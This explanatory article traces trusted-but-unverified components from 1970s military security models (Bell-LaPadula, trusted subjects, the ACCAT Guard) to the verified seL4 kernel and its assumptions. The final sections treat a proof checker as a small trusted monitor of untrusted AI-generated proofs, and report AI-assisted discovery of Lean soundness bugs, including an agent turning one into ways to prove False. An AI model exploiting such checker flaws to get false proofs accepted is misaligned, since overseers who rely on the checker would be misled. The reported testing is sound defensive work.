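# Trusted but unverified components in computer security and AI systems

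## What "trusted" means in computer security

In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the system's security rules. The question of what to do about such components took shape in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to work out which software would keep their files apart. Some of that software needed permission to do things that the rules forbade every other program to do. Much of it also had to run without any proof that it worked. AI systems now raise the same question, because a designer may rely on a trained model, or on a second model that reviews the first one's output.

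In computer security, a trusted component is "one whose failure can break the security policy", and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Ross Anderson gives these definitions in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his 2020 textbook, and credits them to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Calling a component trusted is therefore not a compliment, as it would be for a friend. Anderson's example is an NSA employee in an airport toilet stall who sells key material (the secret values that protect encrypted messages) to a Chinese diplomat. Assuming that nobody authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy. He counts as trusted because the access the agency gave him lets him do the damage, regardless of his character.

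To find the trusted parts of a system, an engineer asks what would happen to the security policy if each part failed or turned hostile. Whether a part is trustworthy is a separate question. Nobody can directly observe that a part won't fail, so the evidence has to come from tests, code inspection, a record of use, or a proof. A component is verified if a proof or an exhaustive check shows that it meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Verification is strong evidence of trustworthiness, but a component can be trustworthy without it.

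The computer scientist Butler Lampson (1990), in *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, calls a system trusted if it really can be trusted to meet its user's needs, which is closer to what Ross Anderson means by trustworthy. Lampson adds a point that the NSA definition leaves implicit, that a trusted system must be trusted *for* something. In security, that something is a security policy, the rules on which accesses or flows of information a system allows. A bank's policy might require two managers to authorise any transaction over $1,000,000, while a defence agency cares more about who reads what. Lampson compares security to legality, since the same act can be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States, and concludes that a system can be secure only relative to a policy.

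### Security levels and the two rules

Military security policy shaped the field. Carl Landwehr's *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (1981) describes how it worked on paper. Information carries one of four sensitivity levels: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. People hold clearances up to a given level, and higher clearances require more extensive background investigations. Some subjects also form compartments, such as one for nuclear weapons, and a reader needs clearance for every compartment a document belongs to.

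A full security level is therefore a sensitivity plus a set of compartments. One level is at or above another if its sensitivity is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. Some levels can't be ranked against each other. For example, Top Secret with no compartments is neither above nor below Secret with the nuclear compartment. Still, the four-step ladder is usually enough to follow the argument.

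When classified documents were on paper, the scheme for protecting them could rely on people. A document sat either in a safe or in the hands of someone whom the government had investigated and could prosecute. As Landwehr points out, a pencil cannot easily leak a document without the knowing cooperation of the person holding it, but a computer program can. The person who runs a program has usually not written it, and the author may have added extra behaviour for his own benefit. A program with a useful visible function and a hidden one that exploits the user's permissions is called a Trojan horse.

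To reason about programs as well as people, the early models divided a computer system into subjects and objects. A subject is an active program working on some user's behalf, and an object is a passive container of information such as a file. Each has a security level. The best-known model came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the US military, and Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, states its two main rules in words:

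- No reading up (the simple security condition): a subject may observe an object only if the subject's level is at or above the object's.
- No writing down (the *-property, pronounced "star property"): a subject may modify an object only if the subject's level is at or below the object's.

Together the rules mean that a program can both read and write a file only when the two are at exactly the same level.

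The first rule is the same as in the paper system. The second stops a program with high access from writing to files that anyone may see, but allows a low program to write into a high file that it cannot read. This looks odd at first, but the rule guards against Trojan horses. Landwehr's example is a program that displays documents on a terminal. Suppose a major with a Secret clearance uses it to open a Secret report, and the program's author has no clearance. The program runs at the major's level, so the first rule lets it open the report. Without the second rule, it could also copy the text into an Unclassified file while displaying it on her screen. The author could then open that file, as he is entitled to, and get the report without anyone having read a file above their own level.

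The ban on writing down makes the copy fail, because the program is running at Secret and the file is at a lower level. The program can still make copies in other Secret files or in Top Secret ones, but the author can't open those.

This is why the second rule binds programs and not people. No rule inside the computer can stop the major from memorising the report and reciting it to someone. The military system deals with that risk through the investigation that preceded her clearance and the legal penalties for mishandling secrets, but nobody has investigated the program. The major can still write an Unclassified letter on the same machine. A program's level may be anywhere up to its user's clearance, so she can write the letter in an Unclassified session, where no program can open a Secret file.

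The two rules would be worthless if a program could change the labels. A Trojan horse that cannot copy a Secret file to a lower level could instead relabel the file as Unclassified. Nibaldi explains that the model prevents this with two further axioms: every object must have a well-defined level, and an object's classification must not change.

A drawback of the *-property is that it compares levels regardless of content. A program that copies one harmless sentence from a Secret file into an Unclassified one breaks the rule just as a Trojan horse does.

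### Reference monitor, kernel and trusted computing base

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James P. Anderson (1972) set out a design for enforcing rules, and most later work starts from it. (He is not Ross Anderson, the textbook author.) His report summarised the work of an expert panel that the Air Force had asked for a research plan. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run his own programs. Walls around the computer room can't stop him, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the running of programs.

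The panel's answer was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
2. It must check every access, with no way around it.
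3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The panel attached a condition to the requirement that the mechanism check every access. If the system suspends checking for some group of programs, its security depends on those programs, so they count as part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

Anderson used a commercial machine of the day, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system, to show how hard it is to meet all the requirements at once. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, acting as a crude reference monitor. But to read a disk or print a page, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off, so the register did not check every access. If GCOS III itself was counted as part of the monitor, the monitor came to between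 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was also not tamper-proof, as several successful break-in exercises had already shown. Anderson thought that every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

The proposed remedy was to collect the security functions in one small place, the security kernel, which is the part of an operating system that implements the reference monitor. Anderson's summary volume defines the kernel as the software part of the reference monitor and access controls, while other writers include the hardware.

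Many real systems had no separate kernel, and even in those that did, other programs could still break the security policy. Designers needed a wider term for everything the policy depended on. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, supplied the standard term, "trusted computing base". The base contains "all of the elements of the system responsible for supporting the security policy", including hardware, firmware, software and the kernel, if there is one. Designers must build it so that nothing outside it has to be trusted. If the base works correctly, the policy holds even when a word processor is full of bugs or hostile.

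That makes the size of the base important. The Orange Book warns that confidence is harder to gain as the base's code grows. When makers add security to an existing system, the base can include most of the operating system, so the Department of Defense put such systems in its lower classes.

### What a proof covers

Testing a system takes less work than proving it secure, but it can't replace proof. Anderson's panel looked at the record of "tiger teams", groups of specialists hired to break into a system, and by 1972 no known team had failed. The panel's more lasting point was that a team's failure would leave the system's security unknown, because a better team might have found a flaw.

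A proof can give more assurance, since it covers every case that the specification describes. Nibaldi sets out three proofs that the field hoped to construct. The first shows that a formal specification of the trusted computing base, giving its inputs, outputs and side effects, upholds the properties of a mathematical model of the policy. The second shows that the source code meets the specification, and the third shows that the machine code correctly implements the source. If all three proofs hold, the code that runs on the machine enforces the policy in the model. Because every security mechanism is inside the base, nobody has to prove anything about the rest of the system.

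Each link relates one description to another, though, and the lower end of the chain is a physical machine. Nibaldi's discussion covers only software and leaves hardware to other techniques, chiefly exhaustive testing. Anderson's panel assumed that the hardware works properly, that the system correctly identifies every user, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the tools used to build the software, including compilers, are free of hidden trap doors or have had their output independently checked.

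A formal model may not capture what the organisation wants. Landwehr observed that the designers of such models had not always recognised how people apply security regulations in practice. A model can also leave out a route for information. The Bell-LaPadula rules govern reading and writing, but a Secret program might signal to an Unclassified one by filling and emptying a shared disk in a pattern that the other program can detect. Security engineers call this a covert channel. The Orange Book treats covert channels separately from the two rules, and for its higher classes it requires developers to document the known channels and how much information they can carry.

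Proof is still useful. A proof of the kernel removes a whole class of mistakes from the part of the system where mistakes do the most damage. But it always shows that the component meets its specification only if certain assumptions hold, and somebody has to rely on those assumptions without having proved them. Some of them can be proved in turn, but doing so introduces others.

The problem of trusted but unverified components therefore has two parts. Some programs must be exempt from the rules because the organisation has legitimate work that the rules forbid. In the Bell-LaPadula model, a program exempt from the *-property is called a trusted subject. Other components, such as the processor or the compiler, may need no exemption, but the system depends on them and nobody has proved them correct. A program can also be both exempt and unproven. Nibaldi notes that a proof covering a trusted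 subject needs an additional model of how that subject may break the general rules. The more duties the subject has, the more complex the model and the proof become.

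## Why some components must be exempt from the rules a system enforces

The *-property bars a program from reading a Secret file while it can write to an Unclassified one, because the program might copy text between them. The first reports setting out the Bell-LaPadula model had concluded that a system must always enforce this rule. Bell (1974) reconsidered that reasoning in *Secure Computer Systems*, the third volume of the reports. He thought it had overlooked programs that will never mix information from different levels, which the rule treated as if they would.

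His revision kept the rule but applied it only to the programs that might mix levels.

### The exemption in the model

Each subject in Bell's model has a clearance, which is the highest level it may ever work at, and a current level, which can change within that limit. S′ is the set of untrusted subjects, C(s) is the current level of subject s, and L(o) is the level of object o. The system satisfies the *-property "relative to S′" if three conditions hold for every subject s in S′ and every object o that s currently has open.

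- If s can append to o without reading it, then L(o) is at or above C(s).
- If s can both read and write o, then L(o) equals C(s).
- If s can only read o, then L(o) is at or below C(s).

A trusted subject is any subject outside S′, and the definition places no condition on it. The original rule is the special case in which S′ contains every subject. If S′ is empty, the conditions apply to no subject, so every state of the system satisfies the property, however much copying goes on. A claim that a system enforces the *-property therefore means little without a list of its trusted subjects.

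Trusted subjects still have to obey other rules. Bell's model includes an access matrix, the same kind of table of permissions that Anderson's reference monitor consults, and it applies to every subject. His appendix gives the checks for each kind of request:

| Request | Checks on every subject | Extra check on untrusted subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Matrix entry; clearance at or above the object's level | Current level at or above the object's level |
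| Append | Matrix entry | Current level at or below the object's level |
| Read and write | Matrix entry; clearance at or above the object's level | Current level equal to the object's level |
| Execute | Matrix entry | None |

The exemption removes only the comparison with the current level, so an exempt program that reads Top Secret files must still hold a Top Secret clearance. The exemption matters most for appending. An untrusted subject may append only to files at or above its current level, but a trusted subject with the right matrix entry may append to a file at any level, since appending involves no check on clearance. Only the matrix then prevents a trusted Top Secret program from writing to an Unclassified file.

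The designers of KSOS (the Kernelized Secure Operating System), built for the PDP-11 minicomputer, used a later version of the model that also left trusted programs partly bound by its rules. According to Landwehr, a trusted function could move information to a lower level but could use only information at or below its own level. For example, a function running at Secret could move Secret text into a Confidential file but couldn't use Top Secret text.

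Bell added in prose that nobody should exempt a subject without first demonstrating that it is trustworthy, meaning that it won't commit the kind of compromise the *-property exists to prevent. But none of the formal rules requires this. Bell treats S′ as a "fixed but arbitrary" set, and his proofs hold whichever subjects a designer leaves out of it.

### A print spooler

The need for exemptions comes up in very ordinary software. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, used the example of a print spooler, the program that keeps a queue of documents for a shared printer. With a Secret report in the queue, it goes like this:

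1. The spooler has to read everyone's documents, so it runs at the highest level on the system, say Top Secret with every compartment.
2. A user working at Secret prints her report. Her program puts a copy in a spool file labelled Secret, so that she can look at it later to see how her job is getting on.
3. The spooler opens the file and prints it. This is reading down, which the rules allow.
4. The spooler tries to delete the file. The kernel refuses, because a Top Secret program would be changing something at Secret.

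Deleting counts as writing because programs at lower levels can see the result. In Bell's model, a directory is an object with a level, and it lists its files, so deleting a file changes the directory. A spooler containing a Trojan horse could read a Top Secret document and then signal its contents to a Secret accomplice by deleting some files promptly and others late.

The usual solution is to make the spooler a trusted process, so that it is allowed to delete the files. Other solutions avoid the exemption, but each has a drawback.

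One option is to label every spool file Top Secret, like the spooler. The spooler can then delete files at its own level, and the user can still submit her job because her program may append to files at a higher level. But she can no longer look at her own file, even to check whether it has printed. The labels also stop matching the documents, so a printer that copied them onto header pages would mark even unclassified documents Top Secret, and somebody would have to correct the markings. Landwehr saw the same danger in ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system used at several Pentagon sites, where a new file received the highest level of anything the job had opened since login. He expected routine overclassification to lead to routine downgrading (releasing information at a lower level), and thought that mistakes and deliberate violations would then be harder to spot.

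Another option is to leave the used files in place. The spooler can't notify a user that her job is finished, because a message from Top Secret to Secret is itself a write down. She can delete her file once she has collected the printout, but files pile up if users forget.

A site could also run a separate spooler for each level. Each one would read and delete files at its own level and need no exemption. But each spooler would then need its own printer, or another program would have to share one printer among them, and that program would have to handle every level. Compartments make this worse, because ten of them allow 1,024 combinations at each classified level.

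Finally, the spooler could change its own level. Bell's rules let a subject drop to a lower current level if the objects it has open are permitted at the new level. The spooler could drop to Secret, print the Secret jobs and delete them. But it could also read a Top Secret job, close it, drop to Secret and write out the contents from its working memory, unless the system treats that memory as a labeled object too. To be safe, the system would have to wipe the memory at every drop, which would erase any record of jobs the spooler kept there.

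A site that printed very little might accept one of these drawbacks. The KSOS designers chose the exemption instead and included "secure spoolers for line printer output" among their trusted processes.

Once the spooler is exempt, it needs other rules to follow. Rushby lists what a secure printing service would have to do: print the correct classification on each header page, never print part of one job inside another, and never feed one user's input back to someone else. The spooler has these duties because it is a printing service, and no comparison of security levels would capture them.

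Even an honest spooler would leak a little information. The time at which a Secret file disappears depends on how many jobs were ahead of it, so a Secret user who watches her file can learn something about how much Top Secret printing is going on. The exemption makes this leak possible, though an organisation may well decide to accept it.

The trusted processes in KSOS also included programs for dumping and restoring files. A backup program can copy every file onto a tape without an exemption if it runs at the highest level and the tape is also marked at that level. Restoring an Unclassified file after a disk failure does require an exemption, because the restore program has to read a Top Secret tape and write to an Unclassified file, as a Trojan horse would.

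### The ACCAT Guard

A spooler writes to lower classification levels as a side effect of printing, but doing so is half the purpose of the ACCAT Guard, which passes messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. The Guard lets messages go up freely but displays each message going down to a human "Security Watch Officer", who decides whether it may pass.

People who worked with paper documents were familiar with lowering a classification. Landwehr describes how a document's author could remove the sensitive parts, or find that it had never needed so high a classification, and agree on the new level with a security officer. The Bell-LaPadula rules don't provide for that decision. They can't distinguish an approved message from a stolen one, because both move high-level information into a low-level object.

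The Guard's builders nevertheless put it on the KSOS kernel, which allows information to flow only upward. Trusted processes therefore had to carry every downward message, and Rushby described their purpose as getting around the kernel's fundamental principle. He thought it unclear what the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security. It must have contributed something, because if it worked, no other program on the machine could send messages down, and the officer's screen was the only way out. But Rushby is right that the kernel did not help with the most important question, whether the right messages were getting through.

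The answer depended partly on the trusted processes, which had to show the officer the whole message and then send exactly what the officer had approved. It also depended on the officer, whose job was difficult. Landwehr notes that a program can hide extra information in legitimate output, for instance by varying the spacing between lines, and that an officer reading for content is unlikely to notice. He also notes that two harmless items can be sensitive together. A picture of the Statue of Liberty could be unclassified, and so could the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", but the two together might be Top Secret. An officer who reviews messages one at a time could approve the picture one day and the caption another.

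Rushby quotes Landwehr's remark that verifying the Guard's trusted processes had "consumed far more resources than originally planned". He took this as support for his view that the kernel was the wrong foundation. The remark is consistent with that view, but it includes no figures and doesn't separate the effort of working around KSOS from the effort of proving anything at all about software that releases secrets. A Guard built another way would still have needed a proof of the release step.

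### Two reasons for an exemption

Landwehr says trusted subjects exist because the *-property is stricter than military security requires. He says formal models generally err in this direction. Everything they allow is secure by the usual definitions, but they also forbid some secure operations. He calls this the safe side to err on, but warns that it can produce a system its intended users won't accept, and cites a trial of a military message system. The KSOS designers similarly attributed their own trusted processes largely to a mismatch between an idealised policy and what real users needed.

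This explanation fits encryption as well as the spooler and the Guard. Rushby discusses a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts whatever the computer sends. The encrypted text depends on every word of the original. Under one common restatement of the *-property, a program may change one object in a way that depends on another only if the object it changes is at the same level or higher. Sending an encrypted Secret message over an Unclassified network breaks that rule, yet the device is built to do this. The organisation doesn't mind if the network carries something that depends on the secret, as long as nobody on the network can read the secret from it.

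Other exemptions arise because the part of the system that enforces the rules has to be able to change the things it protects. In Rushby's example, a kernel shares one processor between two programs, RED and BLACK. When RED gives up its turn, the kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers in an area reserved for RED and loads BLACK's values. Information flow analysis, then a standard method for proving that kernels were secure, required that an operation requested by RED touch only RED's data. This switch also has to touch BLACK's data, so it fails, even though Rushby considers it "manifestly secure".

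The login program must also be trusted, because it decides a user's level before the system can compare that level with a file's. In ADEPT-50, the login procedure checked the user's password, then gave the session the lower of the user's and the terminal's sensitivity levels, with only the compartments that both had. If a faulty login program gave an uncleared visitor a Top Secret session, the kernel could perform every later check correctly and still give the visitor access to Top Secret files.

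Moving the decision to another program doesn't remove the privilege. Landwehr describes a secure version of Unix built at UCLA, whose kernel did not use security levels and enforced whatever permissions were on record. A separate program, the policy manager, determined those permissions and instructed the kernel to grant them. This made the kernel simpler, but the security of the files now depended on the policy manager too.

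The two explanations lead to different remedies. If a program is exempt because the rule is too strict, a better rule might make the exemption unnecessary. For example, a policy could state that a spooler may delete a spool file after printing it. Login would still need its exemption under a reworded rule, because any rule about levels requires something to assign them. The designer can only keep the privileged program small and check it thoroughly.

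Whether downgrading a file requires an exempt program depends on the version of the Bell-LaPadula model. The version Nibaldi described forbids any change to an object's classification, so a program that wants to downgrade a file has to copy its contents into a new file at a lower level, and it needs an exemption to do that. McLean (1987), in a critique of the model, points out that Bell and LaPadula's own version for the Multics operating system has a rule that violates this principle. He finds that understandable, because a model that never let levels change would be too confining. The Multics rule lets a file's level change without an exempt program, but somebody still has to decide when to use it.

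Rushby blamed the trouble on the assumption that one central kernel should impose one policy on every component, not on the trusted processes or the work they did. Because a spooler and a file store need different rules, he proposed giving each component its own policy.

### Deciding which programs to trust

The model defines what a trusted subject may do, but Landwehr's main complaint about trusted subjects in 1981 was that it gave "little guidance for determining which processes" deserved the trust. Military offices routinely reclassified documents, removed their sensitive parts and downgraded them, and the model could handle this work only through trusted processes. He thought the model's main problems lay in what it disallowed. A system based on it had either to follow the rules and do much less for its users, or to do what they wanted and rely heavily on programs that the rules didn't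 cover.

Bell requires a demonstration that a trusted subject does not mix information from different levels in the way the *-property is meant to prevent. This requirement gives little guidance for the Guard, whose trusted processes deliberately move information from the high system to the low one. These processes are acceptable because an officer has approved each message, but Bell's definitions have no term for approval. Before anyone can demonstrate that such a program behaves well, someone has to define good behavior for that program, and a definition written for a spooler won't work for a Guard.

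Trusted processes also make a system harder to verify. Without them, a proof about the kernel would cover every program on the machine. A designer who uses them has to show that each exempt program uses its privileges properly and that no other program can take over those privileges. The designer then has to show that these results and the kernel proof together make the system secure. Rushby found no theory for that last step. He wrote of the kernel and its trusted processes combined, "We do not know what it is that we have to prove!" and concluded that there was no real justification for calling such systems verified.

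His point about the label was fair, since a kernel proof alone does not cover a message that a trusted process has released. But he describes the lack of a general theory, and a designer can still specify a particular spooler and prove that it meets the specification. Landwehr reported in the same year that researchers were working on models for trusted processes within the Bell-LaPadula framework. He also noted that designers could instead write a separate security model for each application and build a kernel to suit it.

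## Keeping the trusted part small and verifying it

Many designers accepted that some programs need exemptions and tried to limit the harm those programs could do. They wanted few exempt programs, each with only the privilege its job required, and a proof that each used that privilege properly.

Williams (1992) wrote *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* for the US National Computer Security Center, which evaluated commercial products against the Orange Book. The guide treats the conduct of programs exempt from the ordinary rules as part of the security policy: "Exemptions in this sense are not a license to violate policy." A system's actual policy is then the rules for ordinary programs plus whatever the exempt programs do. If a formal model leaves out the exempt programs, any proof about it covers a policy that isn't quite the system's actual one.

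Rushby had complained that nobody knew what to prove about a kernel and its trusted processes. The guide partly answers this by saying that the designer should write down, for each exempt program, constraints that rule out abuse of the exemption. Proving these constraints usually takes much less than proving the whole program correct. For example, the program that manages users' terminals is likely to need an exemption because it handles input at many levels. A proof can ignore most of what this program does and cover its main security requirements, which are to give each user a channel to the trusted computing base and to keep that channel from leaking into any other.

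Software can't carry out every duty, so for programs that security staff operate, the guide divides the work between automatic checks, which belong in the formal model, and written procedures for the operator. On the ACCAT Guard, software could check that the outgoing message is the one the officer approved. The officer would have to follow a written procedure to look back through earlier messages for a harmless picture that a new caption would make secret.

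All this was advice, as the Orange Book did not explicitly require vendors to model their exempt programs, and the guide often accepted a covert channel analysis instead. Vendors also tended to leave operators' programs out of their models because few people could run them. The guide calls that argument weak, since those few people could do more damage than anyone else.

### Partial trust

In Bell's model, a program either obeyed the *-property or was completely exempt from it. Later designs, including the GEMSOS security kernel, allowed partial exemptions by giving each process a "view-max", the highest level it may read, and an "alter-min", the lowest level it may write. A process is partially trusted to the extent that its alter-min fails to dominate (be at or above) its view-max.

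Suppose Unclassified is 0, Confidential 1, Secret 2 and Top Secret 3, and leave compartments aside for now. Three programs might have these settings:

| Program | View-max | Alter-min | Downward routes open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor in a Secret session | 2 | 2 | None |
| Downgrader, Secret to Confidential | 2 | 1 | 2→1 |
| Print spooler for every level | 3 | 0 | 3→2, 3→1, 3→0, 2→1, 2→0, 1→0 |

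The word processor needs no trust, because its two levels are equal, so it can't write below anything it can read. The downgrader needs a little trust, because a Trojan horse inside it could copy Secret text into a Confidential file, though not into an Unclassified one. Under Bell's rules, the same program could have appended to a file at any level if the access matrix allowed it.

The spooler gains nothing from the scheme because its two levels span the whole range. A site could reserve one printer for Secret and Top Secret jobs and give its spooler levels 3 and 2, which would cut the downward routes from six to one. A gap of *g* levels allows *g*(*g* + 1)/2 routes, so narrowing it by one level removes *g* of them.

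Compartments are the reason for the wording "fails to dominate". A process might be allowed to read up to Secret with the nuclear compartment (its view-max) and write down to Top Secret with no compartments (its alter-min). The alter-min has the higher sensitivity but lacks the nuclear compartment, so it does not dominate the view-max. The process could copy nuclear secrets into a file for people who have no nuclear clearance. GEMSOS ruled out this particular combination by requiring the view-max to dominate the alter-min.

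The two levels limit where a program can send information, but they don't describe what it does within those limits. A spooler with a Trojan horse would have the same pair of labels as one without, so somebody still has to show that the spooler does only what it should.

### Named exemptions

Exempt programs may also need to break rules unrelated to levels, such as those on who may edit the audit log. The guide suggests sorting exemptions by the requirement they affect. If a program has no auditing exemption, nobody has to examine it to be sure the audit log is safe.

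The Army Secure Operating System (ASOS) built this into its access checks. Each exemption had a name, and the designers could state that every process, trusted or not, obeyed the *-property unless it held the "security_star_exemption". A process obtained an exemption only if two things happened:

1. Whoever generated the system (built and configured it for installation) granted the exemption to that process.
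2. The process that started it, its parent, passed the exemption on.

A program that restores files from a backup tape, for example, has to write to Unclassified files after reading a Top Secret tape, so it needs an exemption from the ordinary rules. The builders would mark it as eligible, and an operator's process holding the exemption would start it. If a Trojan horse in a word processor started the restore program, the restore program would run under the ordinary rules, because the Trojan horse would have no exemption to pass on. If the operator's process started the word processor by mistake, the word processor would get no exemption, because the builders never marked it as eligible. Most ASOS programs could never hold an exemption, and those that could ran with it only when they needed it.

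Named exemptions make exempt programs easier to analyse, but they complicate the access-control mechanism, which every other program relies on and which designers most wanted to prove correct.

### A verified kernel

Klein and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first formal proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. Functional correctness means that the code always does what its specification describes. The kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, which means it runs only a minimum of functions in the processor's privileged mode and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. At the time, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

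The kernel's small size was essential to the proof. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification half as long takes about a quarter of the work. Dividing a specification of size *n* into *k* equal modules could in theory reduce the effort from *n*² to *k*(*n*/*k*)², or *n*²/*k*. Heiser thinks this is very optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original, and the functions of a minimal kernel depend on each other too closely to separate well.

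Even at this size, the correctness proof took 11 person-years, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. It has 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 25 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group in Sydney that created seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design, coding and much new research. The proofs have grown as the kernel has changed and its developers have proved more about it, and they now total 1.3 million lines, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet*.

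Nibaldi had hoped in 1979 for a chain of three proofs, from a model of the policy down to machine code. In some configurations seL4 now has all three:

- The specification enforces integrity (no program changes data without authorisation), confidentiality (no program learns information without authorisation) and availability (no program interferes with another's access to resources).
- The C code implements the specification.
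- The machine code behaves as the C code does. An automatic tool checks this after each compilation, so the argument does not depend on an honest or correct compiler.

A program can use an object only if it holds a capability, which is a token that identifies the object and the permitted operations. The designer decides which capabilities each program gets, and the kernel enforces that decision. The kernel has no built-in security levels or *-property.

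Designers still need trusted subjects. To build something like the Guard, a designer would give only one component channels to both the high side and the low side. Andrew Ruef of the Institute for Defense Analyses describes a similar design in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). It lets a person work with displays from separate security domains, and a small broker is the only software with access to both. The kernel proofs support the claim that nothing else can carry information between the domains, but showing that the broker passes the right information needs a separate proof. seL4 therefore largely provides one assurance Rushby wanted, that no other program can take over an exempt program's privileges.

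### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions under which the results hold:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines that load the kernel and prepare its initial state are correct.
- **Hardware.** The processor matches the formal model, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
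- **Caches and address translation.** The assembly code manages these correctly, and they have no other effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- **The kernel's own use of memory.** People worked out which conditions keep memory behaving normally while the kernel runs. The proof checker confirms that the kernel meets those conditions but can't confirm that the list is complete.
- **Devices.** No device that accesses memory directly, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel.
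- **Side channels.** The hardware model includes every route by which information can travel. Only the confidentiality proof needs this.

The Foundation knows that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The proof of confidentiality covers only the channels in the model, so a program may still learn something about another program's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

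The proof also assumes that the underlying logic is consistent and that the proof checker has checked the proof correctly. The Foundation considers both assumptions much safer than those about hardware and low-level code. It also argues that listing the assumptions helps reviewers, who can concentrate on a few specific points instead of reading thousands of lines of code. The bugs since found in and around seL4 support much of that argument, but they also show that a serious fault can go unnoticed for a long time even when the list is short.

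### Bugs in verified software

Testing gives an independent check on whether a proof's guarantees hold in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) used Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, to look for cases in which a range of compilers turned a correct program into a wrong one. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a proof of functional correctness.

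The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes a result from testing C compilers with Csmith, a random testing tool. Every other compiler tested had bugs in its middle stages, which transform the program before the final machine code is produced, but CompCert had none there. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Random testing can't show that no errors remain, but this result is much more informative than passing a test that every compiler passes, because Csmith had found errors in all the others.

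The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in verified seL4 code since the proof was finished in 2009. It also reports defects in configurations without proofs, and in every kind of unverified code that the verified configurations depend on.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a defect that let a program crash the kernel on x86 processors with virtualisation switched on. The defect had been present since version 4.0.0, in a configuration that had no proof.

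The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a bug on 32-bit Arm processors that the Foundation rated critical. A program with enough authority could remove a page of memory from use, keep its old capability for the page, and then ask the kernel to carry out cache maintenance on that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still in use, so the operation failed inside the kernel and crashed the whole system. The bug affected all previous versions, including verified configurations, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance is correct.

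Four months earlier, Heiser had written that seL4's verification rules out kernel crashes. That is true only if the proof's assumptions hold, and this crash happened because one of them did not. A customer who heard only that the kernel was verified could easily have missed that condition. The same release fixed a fault in how the kernel saves one register when it switches between programs. That fault also affected verified Arm configurations, and it too involved behavior that the proof assumed to be correct.

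These bugs also make the Foundation's record harder to interpret. A crash in a verified configuration doesn't count against "verified code" if the fault lies in an assumption. That is a fair way to judge the proof, but someone deciding whether to rely on the system cares about all its crashes. Still, the bugs fell under the listed assumptions, and auditors can use such a list to decide where to look.

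Version 17.0.0 of the seL4 kernel focused on fixing unverified configurations and on auditing the code in verified configurations that lies outside the proofs, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. Writing new proofs also exposes bugs. Version 16.0.0 fixed several that people found while verifying the kernel's support for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor.

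The proofs covered more of the kernel by the second half of 2026 than in the spring. In March, Heiser listed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm and the proofs for mixed-criticality systems as unfinished. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, has since completed the confidentiality proof. It has also proved functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V processors, and the proof for 64-bit Arm is still in progress. Heiser also noted that the proofs applied only to a single processor core, and verification of a multi-core design was under way.

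### Proofs written by AI

Most of the work on seL4's proofs was manual, so AI models that can write proofs might greatly reduce the labor of verification. Nobody would need to trust the model, because a proof checker would reject its wrong proofs, however many it produced. This arrangement resembles a security kernel, with a small trusted program checking the output of a large untrusted one.

Proofs about real systems have given models trouble, though. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), one of several recent projects to use seL4 as a test, includes a theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. Two reasoning models recognised the setting but misapplied a specialised proof command, and they still failed after several rounds of error messages from the checker. One theorem cannot establish a limit on what models can prove, and the models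 of early 2026 already have stronger successors. *PROMISE* (2026) describes another system, which retrieves related proofs and searches over possible next steps. An attempt counts as a success only when the Isabelle proof assistant, which seL4's developers also use, can replay the finished proof.

Much then depends on the checker, so proof assistants usually confine the critical checking to a small core, called a kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains the danger of soundness bugs in Lean, a proof assistant popular in mathematics. A soundness bug is a kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement. Anyone who can exploit one can obtain a certified proof of the proposition "False", from which any statement follows. The paper says such bugs are rare but not unknown.

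Soundness bugs look less rare now that AI systems are searching for them. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel soundness bug that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three more soundness issues found through adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had turned one of these into two separate ways of proving False.

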